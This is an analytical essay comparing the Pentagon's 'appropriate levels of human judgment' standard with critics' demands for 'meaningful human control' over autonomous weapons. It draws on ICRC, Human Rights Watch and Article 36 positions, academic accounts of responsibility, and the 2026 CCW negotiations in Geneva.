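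CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reasonably argues that the state of today's technology is a bad reason for a ban, since technology improves. But trusting today's weapon because a later one will be better would be equally odd.

### Precedent

Horowitz dislikes the "loop" language partly because ordinary weapons already lack continuous oversight. A gunner, for example, can't call back a shell. The argument is that if the gunner exercised judgment when firing, a commander also exercises judgment when launching an autonomous weapon. The US adds that states have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy".

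The comparison works only if the older weapons chose among targets and did not merely fly to one. The US papers cite weapons of both sorts:

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The aim point | Nothing |
| Hellfire or Javelin missile | The target | The path to it |
| HARM anti-radar missile or SMArt 155 artillery shell | The category of target, and where and when to fire | Which object of that category to hit |
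| Aegis, Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode | What to defend, and when to allow automatic fire | Which incoming object to hit, and when |
| The invented radar-hunting munition | The category of target, the box and the 30 minutes | Which vehicle to hit, anywhere in the box |

The argument should probably leave out the ordinary shell and the Javelin, because being unable to recall a weapon is different from not knowing what it will attack. The HARM and the automatic air defenses are precedents for a machine choosing its targets. But the air defenses react to incoming objects, and a HARM looks for a radar signal that few civilian objects emit, so neither is much of a guide to a weapon that spends half an hour looking for vehicles and recognizes them partly by their shape. Israel's Harpy is a closer match, although its long service shows only that a state can field such a weapon, not that its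 crews always exercised enough judgment.

US officials have also been inconsistent about what the air defenses prove. Meier told the 2016 meeting that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis "are not 'lethal autonomous weapons.'" In 2024, the US told the UN that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon was intended to describe weapons like the Aegis and the Phalanx. The two statements are compatible, since Meier wanted to limit the talks to emerging technology and the definition serves American policy. But if the Aegis is too familiar to belong in a discussion of future weapons, it is weak evidence that those weapons will be fine. In the 2024 submission, the US also said that people's ability to rely on these weapons to select and engage targets makes them "fundamentally different from other weapons", which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to artillery.

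Governments still disagree about when a target counts as chosen by a person rather than a machine. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group that meets in Geneva, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. By September 1, 2026, the delegates were debating an exception for weapons whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. In an automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway reads the exception as covering one identified vehicle, or a convoy moving down a certain road, but not simply any enemy vehicle.

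They also argued about whether the user must determine the moment or circumstances of the engagement. Israel thought the critical judgment was complete once a person had determined the target. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the exact circumstances beforehand, only the expected ones. China pointed out that weapons since the First World War have been triggered passively, so their operators could not know the moment in advance. Mines fit that description, but they are an awkward precedent because most states have since renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty.

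### Does "appropriate" have a lower bound?

A standard flexible enough to fit every case may not forbid anything. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, criticizes the US for not making clear how much human judgment an individual attack needs. The directive's wording adds to the problem because it says designers must *allow* people to exercise appropriate judgment, which is not quite the same as requiring them to. An official could set the "appropriate" level of judgment for some weapon at almost none without contradicting that wording. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint".

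Defenders reply that the minimum comes from elsewhere: the law of war, the required tests and the named officials who must approve the weapon.

The law is the main constraint. In draft articles submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, the US accepts that combatants may rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. The usual rules on military targets and civilian harm also apply. The articles are only a proposal, but the US presents them as a statement of what existing law already requires. They rule out the extreme case, in which a commander launches the munition without finding out what is in the box. That commander has not exercised due diligence, even with approval from Washington.

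The legal minimum is still fairly low. Human Rights Watch says that the person using the weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of a specific attack, because conditions change quickly. Under the US position, the commander can rely on a forecast for the area and period in which the weapon will operate, with no limit on how old that forecast may be when the weapon strikes. The United States also holds that accidental harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war, and that people should be judged on the information they had at the time. That is fair to the commander, but it also means that one who trusts misleading test results in good faith may have broken no rule, so the accuracy of the tests matters a great deal.

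Tests, however, measure how often a weapon goes wrong, not how much a person decides, so a weapon could pass every test and still leave its commander with very little to judge.

The officials can refuse a weapon because its commander would have too little to decide, which is the most direct check on the meaning of "appropriate". Since the directive bans no type of weapon, any minimum has to come from decisions about individual weapons, and nobody outside the department can see those decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. By January 2023, according to Wareham, the department was declining to comment on specific weapons. There is therefore no public record of decisions to show what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, whereas published court rulings gradually clarify vague legal standards such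 as "reasonable care".

Congress requires the defense secretary to report to its defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a more recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. These requirements should make it harder to approve a weapon quietly, but the public won't learn what the department considers acceptable unless the committees publish what they learn.

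American diplomats have lately moved toward more legal language. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, they refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This is a small improvement, because lawyers have more practice at deciding whether someone acted in good faith than whether a level of judgment was appropriate. The Lieber Institute also writes that commanders and operators must be able to override a weapon when necessary. That would be a real minimum, but the directive requires this only for operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

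The best candidate for a lower bound may be in the 2018 working paper, though the US doesn't present it as one. In that paper, the US counts a strike on an authorized target as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorization, for example because the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. It then cites the directive's rule that engagements must not outlast the time the commander intends. A strict reading of that rule would prohibit any search that lasts beyond the period the commander can reasonably foresee, which might be a few minutes over a busy road and several hours over empty sea. This limit would vary with context, as the US wants, but the directive doesn't require the reviewing officials to read the rule that way.

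## The case for meaningful human control over each use of force

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defense minister, promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control." A month later, in *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, pointed out that this promise was easy to keep because someone sets the mission of even the most autonomous weapon. The group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. "Meaningful human control" has since become the main rival to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment."

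The 2013 paper lists three requirements, and says there may be more:

- **Information:** the people planning an attack need to know about the target area, the reason for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the effects the weapon will have in that setting.
- **Action:** a person has to start the attack with a deliberate act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for what happens.

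The list later included the ability to intervene. Article 36 (2016), in a paper for that year's Geneva meeting, asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology and for "a potential for timely intervention", the latter mainly for weapons that operate for a long time.

Much of this overlaps with the directive, which also calls for testing, clear controls and trained operators. The main difference is that Article 36 wants the commander to have recent information about the particular attack. It argues that, in equally complex places, a weapon that roams further or longer is under less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. It agrees with the US that context matters, since a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

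The US argues against making control the goal by citing an operator who presses a button by reflex. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses much the same example to conclude that control has to be informed. That seems the more natural lesson, since the operator lacks information. Article 36 chose "meaningful" over "appropriate" partly because it wanted a general threshold, though it admits that either word is vague until states define it.

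### What counts as one use of force

In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against an adversary, and Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets. Human control over "individual attacks" therefore doesn't require someone to approve every shot.

Suppose a brigade has two days to destroy an enemy tank battalion. Its drones find eight groups of vehicles, one after another, and its guns fire six sensor-fused shells at each group. Each shell releases two submunitions, which scan the ground as they fall and strike the first object that matches a tank's heat signature. That makes 96 submunitions. The demand for human control changes a great deal with the unit it applies to:

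| Unit | What a person approves | Approvals needed | Age of the information when the weapon strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Destroying the battalion wherever the guns can reach it | 1 | Up to two days |
| Attack | Six shells at one group of vehicles in one place | 8 | A few minutes |
| Engagement | One submunition striking one vehicle | Up to 96 | A few seconds |

If control over the operation is enough, software could find the later groups and fire at them without human approval, even if one was a line of farm vehicles. If each attack needs control, an officer has to look at each group and its surroundings before the guns fire. She still doesn't choose which vehicle each submunition hits, and Article 36 warns that the heat of a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match the target settings. Control over each engagement would require someone to view every submunition's sensor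 data and approve the strike within seconds. These submunitions have no link that would allow this, so the rule would effectively ban them.

The critics mostly want control over each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) asked for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations." Article 36 says that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. It fears that militaries will define "attack" so broadly that the word covers whole operations. A commander could then approve a plan that looks lawful overall but includes unlawful strikes.

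Article 36 also wants attacks to have limits in space and time, because the number of targets alone doesn't determine how broad an attack is. The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example strikes only one vehicle, so it makes only one attack however attacks are counted. But it searches 200 square kilometers for half an hour, far more than the shells do.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, instead counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object. Under this reading, set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), each attack begins when a human activates the weapon. The officer who fires six shells therefore launches up to 12 attacks with one decision, and must be satisfied beforehand that every one will be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges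 that others define an attack differently. Its reading has a precedent in the rules on mines, which apply some of an attacker's duties to whoever lays the mine.

So even the reading with the smallest unit of control lets a person activate the weapon without approving each shot, provided they know enough about all the shots that might follow.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The main critics want to ban some weapons that can select their own targets and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch used to put more weight on prohibition, and in 2016 it held that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee control. By 2023, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School wanted a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and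 regulate all the others so that nobody can use them without such control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, keeps this mixture of bans and rules.

The Red Cross reached a similar position in May 2021. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends prohibiting certain types and strictly regulating all the others. The types it would ban are weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC explains what strict regulation of the remaining weapons would involve:

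- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- Their users would have to limit how long they operate, how far they range and how much force they apply.
- Nobody could use them where civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off. Where necessary, they would have to destroy or disarm themselves.

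The two positions differ mainly in how they identify an unacceptable weapon. Human Rights Watch and Harvard ask whether a human has meaningful control, which still needs a definition. The ICRC asks whether people can understand and predict what the weapon will do, then adds conditions, most of which an inspector could check. In the case of the radar-hunting munition, the targets are military by nature, and a half-hour limit might be acceptable if the munition disarms itself afterward. The bus route through the box would rule out the launch, though it might be allowed over empty desert.

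The condition about civilians is also the hardest to accept as written. Warships in a busy strait have merchant ships around them, and a Patriot battery defending a city is surrounded by civilians. Read literally, the condition would forbid automatic fire in some of the places where defenders most need it. A narrower rule, covering only civilians whom the weapon could mistake for targets or hit by accident, would keep most of the protection.

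Many governments want the same combination of bans and limits in binding law. Midway through the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The delegates agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

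### The legal argument

Critics argue that distinction (telling military targets from civilians) and proportionality (weighing expected civilian harm against military gain) require a human to judge each attack in its own circumstances.

Article 36 points out that machines don't apply legal rules. A weapon can fire at heat patterns typical of armored vehicles, but the commander must predict what it will do and decide whether that would be lawful. The law addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack," who are people. Better software wouldn't weaken this argument. But the US also accepts that the law binds people and not machines. They disagree about whether a commander can judge an attack before anyone knows exactly what the target will be.

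The ICRC says that whether a target remains lawful after a weapon is launched depends on the target. An object is a lawful target only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank or a warship will probably still qualify half an hour after launch. A civilian truck borrowed by an army qualifies only while it is being used to carry troops, and fleeing families may be driving trucks of the same shape.

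People are the hardest targets to judge, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Someone putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like someone about to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

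Britain's defense ministry had taken a bolder view in a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes. The note describes a drone that searches for a type of target and asks a supervisor before attacking. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. It conceded that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine, but expected the necessary AI in less than 15 years, a period that has now passed. Software has since become much better at recognizing objects, but proportionality is a different problem because there is no agreement on how many civilian deaths destroying a radar can justify.

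The US replies, more convincingly, that a commander makes the judgment before launch for the whole area and period. The ICRC accepts that the judgment has to come before activation, because nobody can make it afterward if the weapon works without human intervention. So even on the ICRC's reading, existing law doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. It does require a forecast good enough to cover "any and all possible strikes", including reasonably foreseeable changes between launch and impact.

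That is still a demanding standard. The ICRC says that sending an autonomous weapon after troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The earlier launch among 500 civilian vehicles, which had an even chance of hitting one, would clearly fail, but the launch among 20, with a chance of about 4 percent, is less clear. Human pilots also misidentify targets, and the law doesn't treat every honest mistake as a crime. The ICRC would have to explain why a foreseeable error by a machine is worse than an equally foreseeable one by a pilot. Perhaps the best explanation is that a pilot who has doubts can circle and look again, whereas the munition attacks anything that passes its threshold.

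The duty to take feasible precautions includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse someone from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. This bears on the arguments from speed and jamming. A ship's crew facing six missiles may have no alternative to automatic fire, but a commander who can choose between a munition with a working radio link and one without may be legally required to use the one with the link. The US has told the UN that the available alternatives matter, so the two sides may be closer on this point than their wording suggests.

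### The moral argument

Many critics would object to a weapon killing a person whom nobody had considered, even if the weapon could pass every legal test. The advocacy group Article 36 asks whether it is consistent with human dignity to base decisions to kill on "broad parameters that are applied mechanically". The 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross raises a similar concern about replacing human decisions over life and death with sensors and software. On this view, the victim suffers a wrong besides death, because no one weighed the reasons for killing them or had the chance to show mercy.

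The obvious reply is that war has always killed people whom nobody considered. Gunners shell a ridge without knowing who is on it, and a soldier who dies there is no better off because a human picked the coordinates. The critics can answer that the gunners judged that ridge at that time, while a weapon that hunts people may strike at a place and time that nobody assessed. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a single trench for two minutes has considered the people in it about as much as the gunners considered those on the ridge.

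The principle also doesn't match the rules the critics propose. A munition that destroys a radar vehicle may kill the crew without anyone having considered them as individuals. Yet the Red Cross would permit some attacks on such vehicles, because the target is the vehicle and not the people. One defense of this distinction is that using a human body as the trigger is especially degrading, and the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines provides a precedent. But then the moral argument supports a ban on weapons that target people more than it supports control over every use of force.

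Human Rights Watch (2012) makes a more practical case about compassion. A person who sees another human being may hesitate to shoot, and a dictator has to worry that his troops will refuse to fire on their own people. Robots would remove both checks. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that robots also don't kill out of fear or anger. Which effect is larger probably depends on the army. The point about dictators seems stronger, because it holds even if soldiers aren't kind on average, as long as a ruler needs many of them to cooperate. Human control over each attack would preserve that check only if it kept many people involved, so it would do little if ten loyal officers could approve a thousand attacks a day.

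Human Rights Watch has also appealed to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Article 36 cites a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, with active-duty troops the most opposed. The survey is some evidence of public unease, but it is old and covers only one country, so it is weak support for a claim about public conscience worldwide.

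### The argument about responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in 2007, in an article also titled *Killer Robots*. He held that armies can fight justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths they cause, and he argued that no one could if a sophisticated autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Its designers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, and they can't foresee everything a learning machine will do. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, much as it is wrong to use child soldiers, who also act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility.

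The usual reply is that the commander who deployed the weapon is responsible for it. Although the ICRC wants much stricter rules than the US does, it agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for the legal judgment behind it. Its paper does not cover the practical difficulty of holding users to account.

This reply covers more cases than Sparrow allows. A commander who launches a predictable weapon knows roughly what it might hit and can fairly be held responsible for that. Launching an unpredictable weapon is reckless, and the commander can be held responsible for the recklessness. We blame people for letting dangerous dogs loose even though they didn't choose whom the dog would bite, which counts against Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to blame someone for what a machine chose.

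An intermediate case is harder. Suppose honest testing shows a 1 percent chance that each launch will hit the wrong vehicle, and a careful commander sends the weapon into a suitable area, where it destroys a bus. She has probably done nothing wrong. An ordinary bomb could also hit a bus if its fin jammed, and the law already allows for accidents for which nobody is guilty. With this weapon, however, the military should expect about ten such strikes in a thousand launches, and whoever decided that this was acceptable is more likely to be an official who approved the weapon than a commander who used it.

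Sparrow's argument therefore shows that blaming the commander alone is sometimes unfair, but not that responsibility disappears. Article 36 wants accountability to extend to the people who produce and maintain the technology and those who supply the information. The directive names the officials who approve a weapon, but not who answers for a mistake. Control over each attack would make it fairer to blame the commander, since an officer who has just looked at the target area has fewer excuses.

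### Objections to the 2023 directive

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the directive within weeks of its release. They welcomed the new limits on geographic area and thought that reviewing weapons again after modification might address an old complaint about armed drones, which escaped proper scrutiny because they first entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. They also raised objections, some much stronger than others.

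Some are about wording. The 2012 text used "shall" for its requirements and the 2023 text uses "will," which sounds less like an obligation. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department didn't intend to change the meaning, and there is little reason to doubt him, since the department's style guide tells writers not to use "shall."

The new text also drops the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties." Human Rights Watch links the deletion to US resistance in Geneva to the word "control," which the group prefers because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The official said the department wanted to avoid questions about how control differs from judgment. The link seems right, but the deletion has little practical effect, because the phrase was about outsiders seizing a weapon and the directive still requires protection against tampering.

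The definition of "unintended engagement" also changed. In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't mean to target, and it now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the department might no longer try to prevent a strike that hits its intended target but wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The worry is probably overstated, because the definition still covers unlawful collateral damage. But neither version does much about lawful collateral damage, which can still be terrible.

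Klare and Human Rights Watch both noticed that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. Klare reads this as a message to weapons designers that they will win approval if they methodically check off the requirements. A checklist makes approval easier to plan for but doesn't guarantee it. Outsiders can't see how the senior officials decide, so the groups' request for more transparency about reviews and waivers is hard to dispute.

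The groups also object that the United States has no government-wide policy, so police and border guards have no comparable policy. That is true, but the objection applies more to Congress and the White House than to a Pentagon directive.

Their most important objection is that the directive bans nothing. It distinguishes weapons that target people from weapons that target equipment, but mostly to relax the rules for equipment. A drone designed to find and attack infantry would go to the same officials, with the same checklist, as the munition that finds and attacks radars. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for defending against incoming attacks may be legitimate, but not that officials should be able to approve a weapon that targets people or waive the review in an emergency. The directive rules out minimizing failures by never engaging targets, but the critics think that may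 be exactly the right policy for a weapon that selects human beings.

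## Proposals that combine the two standards

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, thinks that even with ordinary bombs, no one person decides at one moment whether a weapon strikes, though people on both sides of this dispute often argue as if someone does. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, she compared descriptions of "meaningful human control," "appropriate levels of human judgment" and similar phrases, and found so many parallels that she considered most of the dispute marginal. Someone who co-wrote early papers on meaningful human control makes a related point for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research center, arguing that the original idea never required physical control over a weapon and that later papers extended it beyond single engagements to the processes and doctrine that armed forces build around their weapons.

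### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control actually means. Her remedy is to look at how militaries work. She talked to more than 50 people involved in targeting and watched exercises and war games. In NATO doctrine, which she draws on, targeting has six phases:

1. Commanders set objectives and the limits on how their forces may pursue them.
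2. Staff develop targets. Intelligence officers establish what a place is, and lawyers advise on whether forces may attack it.
3. Planners choose a weapon that should achieve the effect without too much harm to civilians.
4. A commander approves the plan and assigns units to the targets.
5. The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the damage, which informs the next round of objectives.

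Her example is an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot gets a file that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended bombs, the weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Other people have chosen the target and checked that it is lawful, so the pilot neither gathers intelligence about it nor analyzes the law. The pilot probably never sees the target, because the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot flies to within range, the computer displays a suggested release time, and the pilot presses a switch. If the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, the pilot's superiors may allow the release without a further request for permission.

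Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this F-16 pilot exercises meaningful control. The pilot presses a switch when a computer suggests it, which looks like a reflex, but also expects a particular effect on a known target. Just Security gives the easier case of a pilot who fires at an enemy fighter beyond visual range, and finds meaningful control there even though everything that pilot knows comes from sensors. But those sensors show the target as it is now, while the F-16 pilot has to trust a file. Ekelhof would therefore rather ask whether the military as a whole controls the important decisions.

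Her example shows that the role of the last person in the chain can be a poor measure of how much control people have over an attack. This strike would satisfy a rule that a human must release every bomb, but the pilot's consent adds little to what others have already decided. If a cruise missile flew to the same coordinates with no pilot, few people would conclude that humans had lost control of the attack.

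But the example works because somebody chose that compound. For the radar-hunting munition discussed earlier, the second phase specifies only a type of vehicle, and nobody picks a particular one in a later phase. Ekelhof's account therefore supports the Pentagon's approach better for weapons that fly to a target than for weapons that search for one.

Spreading control over many people also lets each of them rely on the others. In 1999, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Many people had a say in the strike, but none of them knew the building was the embassy. According to the US government, intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and nobody caught the error because the databases used for checking had the embassy at its old address.

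Ekelhof still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a threshold for acceptable behavior if states apply it to the whole chain. She warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* also treats control as a requirement on design and development, because an operator can influence a system only if its design allows it. The directive gives designers a similar duty.

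### Tracking and tracing

Ekelhof explains where people exercise control, but not how much is enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for this in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The test applies this idea to machines together with the people who design and use them, and sets two conditions.

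The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each engagement.

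Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition to protect friendly aircraft. She wants it to destroy enemy radar vehicles, but not if there is a bus beside the radar or the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. The munition responds to her reason for attacking but not to her two reasons for holding fire, so it fails the tracking condition.

Engineers could fix part of this by making the munition break off when another large vehicle is near the target. If it can turn away until three seconds before impact, a bus traveling at 60 kilometers an hour can still cover 50 meters in that time, so the munition would have to check for vehicles at least 50 meters beyond its blast radius. It still couldn't learn about a ceasefire without a radio. The commander can make both problems less likely by shortening the search and sending the munition over empty desert. It seems fair to count those limits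 toward tracking, because the two philosophers' "system" includes people and procedures as well as the machine.

Tracing can fail even if every person involved is competent. An engineer might know that the software mistakes a common civilian truck for a radar vehicle when it rains, but not know where anyone will use the munition. The commander might know the area and the forecast, but not that the software makes this mistake. Together they have the facts they need, but neither understands what launching the munition there is likely to do.

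| Use of the munition | Tracking | Tracing | Does a person approve the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour search across a bus route, by a commander who doesn't know the software's weaknesses | Missed | Missed | No |
| The same search, by a commander who knows them and accepts responsibility | Missed | Met | No |
| Five-minute search over empty desert, by the same well-informed commander | Largely met | Met | No |
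| Radio link added, with an operator who has two seconds per image and, like everyone else involved, doesn't know the weaknesses | Probably missed | Missed | Yes |

So this form of meaningful human control allows a person to launch a weapon and leave it alone, whereas the strict form allows this only if that person knows enough about the particular attack. This form of control can also be absent even when someone approves every strike.

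The conditions also don't settle how responsive a weapon must be, or whose reasons count when a commander and the lawyers disagree. Tracing requires only one person who understands, and that could be a junior engineer with no power to stop the launch. Reviewers would have to add thresholds, as they do with the word "appropriate." The test is still useful because it requires reviewers to list the facts that ought to stop an attack and then check whether anything would stop it.

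### From human-machine interaction to a joint phrase

In 2019, the states in the Geneva talks agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft, according to the Lieber Institute. Under these principles, humans stay responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons, and "human-machine interaction" at various stages of a weapon's life should keep its use lawful. That phrase avoided a choice between control and judgment. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, relies on principle (h), which recognizes that the new technology can help armies comply with the law of war.

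By 2025, the experts' working draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control." Reaching Critical Will reports that Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the phrase's supporters, and that Austria and Belgium also wanted the word "meaningful." Israel, Russia and the US opposed the phrase. The US again refused the term "human control" at the March 2026 session. During that session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

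The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept "human judgment and control" in his draft report of July 2026, with a clarification that this need not mean constant direct control. In August, he suggested "control and human judgment" instead. The new order meant that "human" no longer described "control," and delegates spent much time on it at their last session, which began on August 31. An automatic United Nations transcript records their reasons:

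- Israel welcomed the change because the old wording invited people to read it as requiring ongoing human control.
- The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an armed force needs.
- Pakistan objected that a reader might think a machine could control itself.
- Belgium recalled that "human judgment and control" was already a concession by states that had wanted meaningful human control.

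Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked the delegates to attach "human" to both words.

They disagreed more seriously about what has to happen after launch. The chair proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sufficient in every case, though the law also requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Israel worried instead that the proposal would require a human decision about each use.

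Ireland wanted people to retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway read the Irish idea more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a new judgment at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway's reading seems right, and it leaves room for automatic air defense, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a munition that searches for half an hour without a radio.

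The US position had shifted somewhat since March. According to Pakistan's delegate, the US proposed that morning that people would give effect to their judgments "through direct or indirect control," including by measures taken before use. In the afternoon, the US listed three measures that it considers always necessary under the law of war: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It also wanted to strengthen the draft's statement that users "can" limit a weapon's effects. But it wanted measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible."

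The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, with "control and human judgment" in the text. Hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair had also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. This nearly matches the wording in the Pentagon's 2023 glossary, so the two sides are now close on what it means for a person to select a target.

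They are much further apart on restrictions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it contained no ban on weapons that target people. The draft also omitted an earlier rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

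### The review conference

The review conference opened on November 16 and ended before dawn on November 21. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to several meetings being cancelled earlier in the week.

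Under the compromise that followed, the expert group will work for two more years and recommend, among other things, whether the instrument should be binding. If states choose a binding one, it could join the convention's protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that this path was "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in October 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

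Those states could negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions when talks under it disappointed them. Such a treaty could include a strict standard of control, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, probably including the US. The November outcome doesn't oblige the Pentagon to change its directive.

### Whether the joint wording hides the disagreement

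Critics can object that states agreed on "control and human judgment" only because each can read it as it likes, so a government could accept the phrase without changing what it does. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Belgium wanted the measures that put the phrase into practice to be mandatory, whereas Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

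The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* raises a separate doubt about whether the stricter standard ever differed from existing law. Commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about an attack, for example, so a rule that repeats this duty adds nothing. If the other elements also repeat existing law, diplomats have spent years debating terms for requirements that already apply.

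The label for the standard probably matters less than the duties that come with it. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack either meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control." It considered the characterization of the standard more important than the term. Limits on targets, time and area are specific enough for a lawyer to check. Delegates who could not agree on the word order still wanted many of the same measures.

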